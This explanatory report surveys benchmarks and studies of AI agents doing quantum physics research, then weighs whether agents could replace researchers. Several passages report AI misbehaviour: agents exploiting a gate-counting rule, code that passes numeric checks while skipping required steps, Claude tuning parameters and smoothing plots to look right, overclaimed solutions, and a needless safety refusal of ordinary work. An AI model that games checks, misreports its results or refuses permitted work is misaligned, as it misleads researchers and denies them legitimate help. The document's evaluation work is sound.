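An agent can report a number it never measured, or measure badly and still get close to the correct value by luck. Guo and colleagues built Quantum-Harbor, a virtual laboratory in two parts, to detect both problems.

The setup has two parts. In the first, the agent can read the device's specifications and a laboratory notebook, whose entries may be out of date, and can submit experiments through the Model Context Protocol. Each experiment returns raw data, such as one bitstring per shot. The second part, which the agent cannot see, simulates the device. It stores the device's true properties, including how quickly the qubits decay and how often the readout is wrong, and logs every experiment.

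If the answer is a number, the grader recomputes it from the log. For example, if an agent reports that a qubit stays in state 1 for 32 microseconds, the grader checks this by fitting the decay in the logged data. If the agent copied the number from the notebook and never ran the measurement, the log contains no data to support it. If the answer is a set of control settings or a design, the grader tries it on fresh simulated data, so settings that only suit the data the agent collected will fail. This grading would probably have exposed the mixed-up atom labels in Pasqal's graph-colouring test, because the grader starts from the raw bitstrings and uses the correct atom for each bit.

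Experts wrote the tasks, and a second expert reviewed each one. They cover measurement, control, error correction, compilation, simulation, and communication and sensing. Of the tasks, 39 are graded pass or fail, seven rank designs by a quantity such as run time, and three only test the infrastructure and do not count. Contributors could include misleading information, but only of a kind that occurs in real laboratories, and a competent experimentalist had to be able to find the solution. Each system had three separate attempts at each task, with three hours per attempt and internet access.

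### The decoder and the notebook

One of the tasks concerns error correction. An error-corrected quantum computer spreads each logical qubit over a patch of physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for signs of errors. A program called a decoder works out from these signs which errors probably occurred. The size of a patch determines its distance. A patch of distance 3 can correct any single error, and one of distance 5 any two.

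The agent operates a simulated chip of 114 superconducting qubits, with three patches of distance 3 and one of distance 5. It has to tune the decoder for a CNOT gate between logical qubits. The chip performs this gate by lattice surgery, which merges neighbouring patches and then splits them again.

The notebook contains earlier measurements on separate patches and a recommendation to reuse the decoder settings that came from them. The recommendation is bad because merging the patches creates correlated errors along their shared boundary, which cannot appear in measurements of separate patches. Suppose that each of two qubits has an error in 1 per cent of cycles. If a decoder treats the errors as independent, its estimate is that both occur together in one cycle in 10,000. If the merged boundary produces the pair once in 500 cycles, that estimate is 20 times too low. The decoder may then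 attribute the signs of these errors to other qubits and apply the wrong correction.

To pass, the agent must choose settings that keep the error of the distance-5 patch below 0.1 per cent per cycle. The average error on eight test circuits for the CNOT gate must also be below 17.5 per cent, and each circuit's error must be below 18.5 per cent. The strongest agents ignored the recommendation and measured the merged patches directly. The best run had a patch error of 0.067 per cent per cycle and an average CNOT error of 13.1 per cent on fresh data.

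The difficulty is realistic because the notebook's measurements are genuine and its recommendation would be sensible for separate patches. An agent has to recognise that the new operation changes the physics, and then use part of its budget for checking.

### 479 passes in 1,989 trials

The 17 systems made 1,989 attempts at the pass-or-fail tasks and failed 1,510 of them.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
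|---|---|---|
| Passed | 479 | 24% |
| No answer submitted | 937 | 47% |
| Wrong science | about 309 | 16% |
| Broke the submission rules | about 264 | 13% |

Most agents that submitted nothing had not crashed. Many were still running experiments when time ran out, and seven systems used up their budget in more than 60 per cent of their trials. A longer limit might turn some of these failures into passes. Some agents already had usable results but discarded them when it was time to submit.

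About 39 per cent of the answers that followed the submission rules were scientifically wrong. For a researcher who relies on an agent, a wrong answer is more dangerous than a missing one because it looks like a result. The average includes weak systems, so it overstates the risk with the best ones.

The repeated attempts matter most for interpreting a published demonstration. Of the 663 combinations of a system and a task, 249 passed at least once, but only 34 per cent of those passed all three times. Given the total of 479 passes, about 85 combinations passed three times, 60 passed twice and 104 passed once. So when a randomly chosen trial succeeds, another attempt by the same system at the same task succeeds only about two times in three. The strongest systems are probably more consistent, but one successful run, which is all that Dalyac and colleagues report for each experiment, is still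 weak evidence that the agent would succeed again.

Simulation and many-body physics, the category closest to Pasqal's first two experiments, was the hardest. The top three systems passed 64 per cent of these trials, and the other fourteen passed 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models behind the Pasqal agent, was among the 17 systems tested. According to the headline of 新智元's October article, GPT-5.6 and Opus were well ahead of the field, so 64 per cent is probably the better guide to the Pasqal agent's reliability on such tasks.

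Every system failed the same two tasks. In one, the agent can experiment for a while on a 60-qubit circuit with six adjustable parameters. It then receives 40 new parameter settings and has to predict, without further measurements, how strongly each of the 1,770 pairs of qubits is correlated at each setting. In failed runs, the agent often used much of its budget on measurements that provided little information. The other task was to design a two-qubit gate. Reviewers confirmed that both tasks can be solved.

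Scores on general tests do not predict these results well. Eight of the systems score between 54 and 62 per cent on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business tasks, but their QIQCBench scores span almost the whole range. The order is more stable within quantum engineering, where the same three systems also lead on the seven tasks that rank designs.

The main limitation is that Guo and colleagues used only simulated hardware for these results, although Quantum-Harbor can connect to real machines. Real devices can fail in ways that a simulator's makers did not anticipate. The paper also has no score for human experts under the same three-hour limit, so it is unclear how the best system's 78 per cent compares with an expert's performance. With 117 trials per system, chance alone gives that figure an uncertainty of about four percentage points, and the choice of tasks adds more.

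The systems are also no longer the newest. Other quantum tests had included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by October, and newer models may well do better on QIQCBench.

### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

Other benchmarks test only programming, without the laboratory. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) translated 350 exercises from a Microsoft course into Qiskit and gave them to 16 models with seven kinds of prompt, for a total of 39,200 attempts. Each model had only one attempt at each exercise with each kind of prompt, and it could not run its code and correct it. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can write on the first try, which is only part of what an agent does.

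GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 83.1 per cent, and the weakest model scored 32.3 per cent. The models passed 82 per cent of the exercises on Simon's algorithm, a textbook procedure, but only 34 per cent of those where they first had to turn a logic problem into a form that a quantum search can handle. Agents that work from papers may well have the same difficulty, because a theory paper often leaves the reader to formulate the experiment.

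Cruz-Benito and Faro also found that in 43 per cent of the failures, the code ran normally but produced the wrong quantum state. An agent that corrects itself by reading error messages would miss these, because they produce no message unless someone has written a test for the right answer. Feedback does help with the many failures that come from outdated or misused commands. *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) cites research in which running the code and returning the result to the model substantially improved quantum programs. GPT-5.5 could therefore probably score higher than 83 per cent as an agent.

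*ORBIT-Q* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests agents on 12 programming tasks of the kind that researchers face. One is to optimise a circuit of 512 qubits. The circuit's full state is far too large to store, but the circuit has few layers and the quantity to optimise involves only a few neighbouring qubits. Distant qubits cannot affect that quantity, so the agent has to choose a method that leaves them out of the calculation.

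Each solution first had to give the right numbers. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the code did what the task required, and people decided the unclear cases. The second check was necessary because some programs got the right numbers while avoiding the required software, skipping a step or optimising a substitute for the physical quantity in question. The Pasqal agent took a similar shortcut when it used an unsuitable observable.

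OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 10 of the 12 tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved nine. Two of Claude's three failures were refusals, because its safeguards wrongly flagged ordinary work with the quantum software as a cybersecurity risk. A difference of one task is weak evidence of which agent is better, and GPT-5.5 was also checking its own work. Even the best agent's passing solutions took on average 2.2 times as long to run as an expert's program.

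Zhang and Chen also gave Codex a checklist of ways to make programs faster. The checklist reduced the estimated cost from $18.00 to $13.29, but Codex solved no more tasks and its programs were no faster on average. Written guidance can save an agent a lot of searching without improving its results. TensorCircuit-NG, the software that performed best in the comparison, is Zhang and Chen's own. This affects their ranking of software more than their ranking of agents, since all the agents used the same package.

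| Benchmark | Task for the AI | How it checks the answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIQCBench | Run and interpret simulated experiments | Logged data, hidden settings and fresh tests | 78% |
| ORBIT-Q | Write and test a research program | Numerical test, code audit and human review | 10 of 12 |
| Qiskit QuantumKatas | Write an exercise solution in one attempt | Fixed tests on a simulator | 83% |

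The graders can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of several collections of quantum programming tasks, carried out at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. On one topic in the researchers' own new benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 per cent with a grader that checked quantities the prompts had never specified. When the researchers removed those checks, the same answers scored 94.1 per cent. In an older benchmark, they found tests that never ran and 17 tasks with failures they linked to the benchmark's own code.

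A low or high score can therefore come from a faulty grader. Seefried and colleagues also found that scores on some tests are nearing the maximum. GPT-6 Astra solved 98.7 per cent of the standard version of Qiskit HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, but 63.8 per cent of the hard version. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant gap between the two best models on any of the five established test sets.

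### Proof instead of testing

A test covers only the cases that someone tries. Testing a large quantum program can be impossible, because no ordinary computer can simulate it and no existing quantum computer can run it. Even when hardware can run a program, testing is limited because measurement disturbs the quantum state and, as *QEDIA* (2026) explains, nobody can copy an unknown state to examine it later.

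A mathematical proof can show that a program is correct for every permitted input without running it. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues at Google used this approach in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026). They had teams of Gemini 4 agents write quantum programs along with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The researchers first write a specification, which states what the program must do and how its cost is counted. They leave gaps for the program, its cost and the proofs, and the agents fill them in. The statement about correctness is a Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. In ordinary programming, it means that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. A quantum state can satisfy a condition partly, with a value between 0 and 1.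 In simplified form, the triple then says that for every starting state $\rho$,

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Theta\rho)\;\le\;\operatorname{tr}\big(\Psi\,P(\rho)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ is the precondition, $\Psi$ the postcondition and $P(\rho)$ the state after the program. The left side measures how well the starting state satisfies $\Theta$, and the right side measures how well the final state satisfies $\Psi$.

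The proof works backwards from the postcondition. For example, suppose a program applies H to qubit 0 and then a CNOT, and its postcondition is the equal superposition of 00 and 11. Undoing the CNOT gives an equal superposition of 00 and 10, and undoing H gives 00. The precondition is therefore that both qubits start in 0, which guarantees that the program produces the required state.

An agent could try to cheat by weakening the theorem or adding a convenient assumption, so a separate program compares every submission with the original specification, which the agents cannot change. People can review the specification once and then trust any solution that passes, without reading the agents' code.

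The cost in the table is the number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a kind of gate that takes a lot of resources to run on error-corrected machines.

| Program | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290× |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
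| Motion in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Energies of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |

A fifth problem was to search a list using several queries at once, and the agents cut the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

Proofs contributed little to the largest reduction, which was for the arcsine function. The agents first worked with a restricted set of gates that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and this alone brought the figure down to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times below the earlier one. Lifting the restriction and relying on proofs reduced it by another 11 per cent. The three scientific simulations are better evidence for the method, because their circuits are far too large to test.

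The main idea in the fusion program was to calculate the forces on the electrons using their positions instead of their momenta. This let the program use the rule that at most two electrons can share a point. The program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, and together these changes give roughly the twelvefold saving. Shirobokov and colleagues say the scientific programs still need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines will have.

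### What a proof would have missed

The proofs guarantee that a program meets its specification on an ideal machine using no more than the stated resources, but not that the specification describes what the researchers want. In some cases, agents exploited a specification's rule for counting Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits, to lower the official count without improving the circuit. The checker could not reject such solutions until the rule was changed.

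The Pasqal agent's unsuitable observable would have gone undetected in the same way. Suppose the specification for the triangular lattice had required only that one third of the atoms be excited at the end. A program that produced the ordered pattern and one that spread the excitations evenly over the three sublattices would then both have valid proofs. Adding the staggered magnetisation to the specification would distinguish the two programs, but someone would have to know to add it.

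Google's method also could not accept Pasqal's analog programs as they are, because it describes programs as separate operations such as gates and measurements. A proof about an ideal machine would not show whether the signal survives FC1's noise.

The mix-up of atom labels would have been easier to catch this way. The rule that each bit must belong to the right atom is simple to state, and a computer can check whether the analysis code follows it. An ordinary test with four atoms in a known, asymmetric pattern could also have caught the mix-up.

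## Will such agents replace human researchers?

Agents already do most of the programming and calculation in some research projects. In one well-documented case, an agent did work that a professor would normally give to a graduate student. People still decided which questions were worth pursuing and whether to believe the answers. It is uncertain how long this will last, because models released since July have outperformed experts at some of the decisions the Pasqal physicists made themselves.

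### What the researchers expect

Dalyac and colleagues think agents will take over the engineering and leave the science to people. They write that forming hypotheses, criticising them and interpreting data "remain irreducibly human". In their view, researchers become more important because they no longer have to divide their attention between science and engineering.

Jurczak puts more emphasis on how few people the work now needs. Geekweek quotes him as saying that he can do it alone from his couch in Dallas, and adds that single researchers can now run experiments that used to take a team. He is more careful in Quantonation's post, where he says he "took part" from his couch and recommends a long dialogue between researcher and agent, with checks at every important step. He wrote the preprint with three co-authors at Pasqal, so it does not show anyone working alone. He also has experience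 in the field, as the preprint cites a 2020 paper on neutral-atom machines that he wrote with Henriet and others. His literary project is a better example of one person doing a team's work, but an ordinary computer could give him the right answers there.

Beatriz Yankelevich, the MIT graduate student whose agents calibrate superconducting chips, told OpenAI that she now spends most of her time interpreting results, devising experiments, planning the agents' next steps, reading and writing. This is one person's experience, published by the company that sells the model.

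*Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a debate about the longer term between two physicists at an American Physical Society meeting in March. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years, based on the growth in their number of parameters, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only people can do it. But both also predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade, so they disagree less about the future than their speeches suggested.

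### Writing code and doing calculations

The case for replacement is strongest for problems like those in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one, and an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. Each problem has an answer, usually a number, that is hard to guess but easy to check.

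One problem concerns the entropy of a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically without the calculation failing at the end points, where the equations become singular. One of that paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas where they no longer applied.

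| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The graders initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' own solutions. Each model had only one run, so Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent.

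Someone had already turned each of these problems into a definite calculation, usually one that extends a known result by known methods. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems and point out that a physicist reaches such a calculation only after building a theory and finding a question worth asking about it.

Experiments also involve physical work, and people still make the chips and align the optics. Schwartz (2026), in *Vibe physics*, gives the example of reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a flange by feel. He expects such work to need people for the foreseeable future, because a robotic hand that could do it would be very hard and expensive to build.

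### Choosing what to measure

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divided research work in nearly the same way as the Pasqal team. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the Pasqal agent's two models, wrote the code and ran the experiments. A "Researcher", either a person or another model, decided what to try next and what to conclude. The eight tasks came from AI research and included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

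Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then compared the computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If an expert reached a final score after 40 hours and the model matched it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The result is more impressive because it compares the model's average with the best human attempt.

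The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their progress beyond it is steadier.

It is harder to say what this means for the Pasqal agent's unsuitable observable. In TasteVal, people set the problem and defined the score, and the Researcher could see a score for each solution it submitted. On the triangular lattice, the Pasqal agent had no score that would get worse if it measured the wrong quantity. A model can evidently choose experiments very well once someone has defined success, but the Pasqal agent went wrong in deciding what would count as success.

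### Deciding whether to believe the result

In December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole research project in particle physics. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations fail near one kink in its distribution, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz limited himself to text instructions and never edited a file. The paper took two weeks, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of his time. He estimates it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

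After three days, the first full draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. Later it drew an uncertainty band that left out a source of uncertainty it considered too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. A worse error was at the start of the paper, where Claude had copied the central formula from a different physical system. All the later results depended on that formula. Schwartz missed the error at first and needed hours to confirm it, but Claude fixed it after a short instruction. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught some of one another's mistakes, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms.

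Models can be better at finding mistakes in other people's work. In *AI for peer review, ft. Claude Fable*, Malinowski (2026), a physicist at the quantum-computing company IonQ, had them check his own papers. In the first paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an error in the formula for the error bars that had made the uncertainty about 30 per cent too small. None of his collaborators or reviewers had noticed it. The second paper was harder, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to reproduce two of its plots. They found one bug in their code when he told them to keep looking, but he had to work out himself that their simulation included too few states of motion. The newly released Claude Fable then reproduced all the plots at the first attempt.

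This suggests an easy precaution for the Pasqal workflow, a separate agent that only looks for errors. Dalyac and colleagues do not report trying one. It might well have noticed that the specification left out the source paper's order parameter.

The newest models still have trouble judging their own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An earlier round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). None of these tasks were in physics, but the Pasqal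 agent also relied on a first attempt when it blamed the quantum processor for its own labelling error.

Scores on these tasks can change quickly. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. In November, Hong reported 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's score rose by 17 percentage points while Astra's stayed the same.

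### Choosing the question

AI-Mandel, the system in quantum optics that chooses its own research questions, is the most direct evidence that a machine can form hypotheses in this field. Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, built it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now far behind the best. It works in several steps:

- One agent receives three random abstracts and a pair of concepts that another program considers promising but unexplored in combination. It proposes an idea that joins the two concepts.
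- Two more agents reject ideas that are not new or not feasible, and explain why so that the first can revise them.
- A fourth agent translates each accepted idea into instructions for PyTheus, a program that searches for an optical set-up that would carry it out.

AI-Mandel produced 187 ideas, and PyTheus found a design for 184 of them. The three researchers went through the designs, picked the seven they found most interesting, and developed two into papers.

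People still chose the field and the design tool, and they rejected about 96 per cent of the designs. AI-Mandel also missed the most valuable part of one of its own ideas. It had proposed a way to exchange the states of two distant qubits that share no entanglement. When Arlt and colleagues analysed the design, they found that it contained a new form of quantum teleportation, which AI-Mandel had devised for the exchange without identifying it as new.

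Schwartz thinks that models have plenty of creativity but lack "taste", by which he means a sense of which directions are promising. Chandra and colleagues say much the same. In their experience, agents that have to invent problems concentrate on details a physicist would find dull, and agents that get stuck are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem. They admit they can't quantify this.

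*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in the same area went on to publish in 2026. The proposals reached about 26 per cent of the human level in matching the literature those researchers cited, and 18 per cent in matching their ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later ones did, so newer models do not necessarily do better by this measure.

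But a low score does not show that the proposals were bad, because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. The teleportation scheme might have been such an idea. Ginsberg complained that language models give the consensus answer, while he thinks physicists do their best work when they depart from it. By his standard, *IdeaTaste* is wrong to score proposals by whether anyone pursued them.

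It can also be hard to say what a question means. For *Can AI answer open questions in physics?*, Malinowski collected a week of quantum-physics preprints and looked for questions they left open. He discarded most of them as too vague, too broad or dependent on hardware, which left 48 questions from 33 papers. GPT-5.5 Pro produced purported solutions to 42 of them, from 30 papers. Malinowski wrote to each of those papers' authors and received 16 replies. Three confirmed a solution, nine described partial or unclear progress, and four said the model had made a false claim or misunderstood the problem.

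In one of the partial cases, a paper's authors hoped to extend their method of proof to other systems. The model applied the method to a whole family of similar systems and reported success. One author replied that this was not what they had meant, because nothing in the result was unexpected.

Dalyac and colleagues cite this test as evidence that agents lack the unwritten knowledge and judgment that discovery requires, while Malinowski called it "a win for the AI physicist". Both have a point, because the model settled three questions that specialists had left open, without expert guidance, but anyone who had relied on its own claims would have greatly overestimated its success. Malinowski is partly to blame for this, as he says, because he had not asked for detailed proofs that the authors could check.

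### Is the limit permanent?

The evidence in the Pasqal preprint does not justify Dalyac and colleagues' use of the word "irreducibly". It shows two mistakes by an agent built on two models in mid-2026, and they don't explain why no future model could choose the right observable or find a labelling error. They also describe AI-Mandel as a system that chooses its own research question, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that forming hypotheses is irreducibly human. Chandra and colleagues take a more defensible position, describing similar weaknesses but stating that their observations are not claims about the future of AI.

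The trend in TasteVal does not prove the opposite, because its tasks were designed to give quick, clear feedback, which much of physics does not provide. A model could keep improving at such tasks for years and still be a poor judge of whether a faint signal is a new phase of matter. Still, I would not count on the limit lasting, since Fable solved in one attempt what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to solve.

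Humans may still be needed to take responsibility for papers, however capable agents become. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but arXiv does not allow it because a language model cannot take responsibility for a paper. He agreed with this reasoning and took full responsibility himself. Such a rule ensures that someone has to answer for each paper, but it does not guarantee work for the rest of the team.

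Schwartz's own paper shows how replacement could begin. The project needed no student, though it needed the professor as much as ever and nobody lost a job. Schwartz now runs four or five projects at once and says he does all his research with language models. He expects physicists to use the extra capacity to work on harder problems rather than write more papers. If so, physicists could have as much work as before, though it might not go to the same people.

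### Can newcomers recognise a wrong result?

Dalyac and colleagues hope that agents will open quantum experiments to a much broader community. Jurczak has in mind scientists, engineers and analysts who have a question but no training in quantum hardware. The three tests by Dalyac's team provide little evidence about such users, because specialists supervised every test. The Delft project is more relevant because its user was new to quantum programming, and that user did not notice the inflated fidelities.

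Schwartz's experience suggests that newcomers would often miss such errors. He has worked in quantum field theory for decades, yet he at first missed a wrong formula that was central to his own paper. Newcomers would also have trouble judging whether a correct result matters. Malinowski made this point about the extended proof method, which was trivial to its authors but might have surprised a less expert reader.

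A second model can help, as it helped Schwartz, but a model that rates its own output above better work may not judge that output reliably. Newcomers are in a much stronger position when the answer is easy to check. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical expertise have already prompted agents to solve open problems. Their example is a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory, and counterexamples are usually far easier to check than to find. Graph colouring has some of this advantage because a short program can confirm that no linked points share a colour, but a claim to have prepared a particular phase of matter has no equally simple check.

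Cost will also affect who benefits. Running GPT-6 Astra with web search on all 50 physics problems cost $116, which most universities could afford. But Chandra and colleagues expect more advanced problems to need much greater resources. Theoretical physics has been relatively open to poorer institutions because it needed little equipment, and it could become less open. DeepSeek and GLM, the two models in their test whose weights are free to download, solved only about half of the problems.

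### How would students learn to check the work?

Chandra and colleagues say some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects, in which a new student learned the literature and techniques and produced an original result. They now consider such problems unsuitable for beginners unless everyone understands that the purpose is practice.

Schwartz acknowledges that this kind of grunt work is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and that he was relieved to hand it over. Even before AI, working with a student on this problem would have been slower than working alone, but supervisors accepted the delay in order to train someone. By his estimates, the problem takes two weeks with Claude and a year or more with a student, which makes it tempting to use Claude instead.

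Malinowski's review of his second paper shows how the ability to spot errors may be lost. One of the bugs in the AI's simulation was a mistake he had once made himself. He had seen at once that something was suspicious and worked hard to fix it, but the models did not notice until he told them to look again. Schwartz likewise knew which standard cross-checks to ask for, and each exposed errors that Claude had not looked for. Neither account proves that people can learn to spot such errors only by doing routine work, and none of these studies followed students who had used agents from the start.

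Schwartz advises students to learn what the models do well and badly, and to consider experimental science, where thought alone cannot replace measurement. The advice is sensible, but laboratories are automating their routine work too. Yankelevich could write instructions for her agents because she knew how to run each measurement and what a good result looked like. A student who joins her group now could leave those measurements to the agents from the first day.
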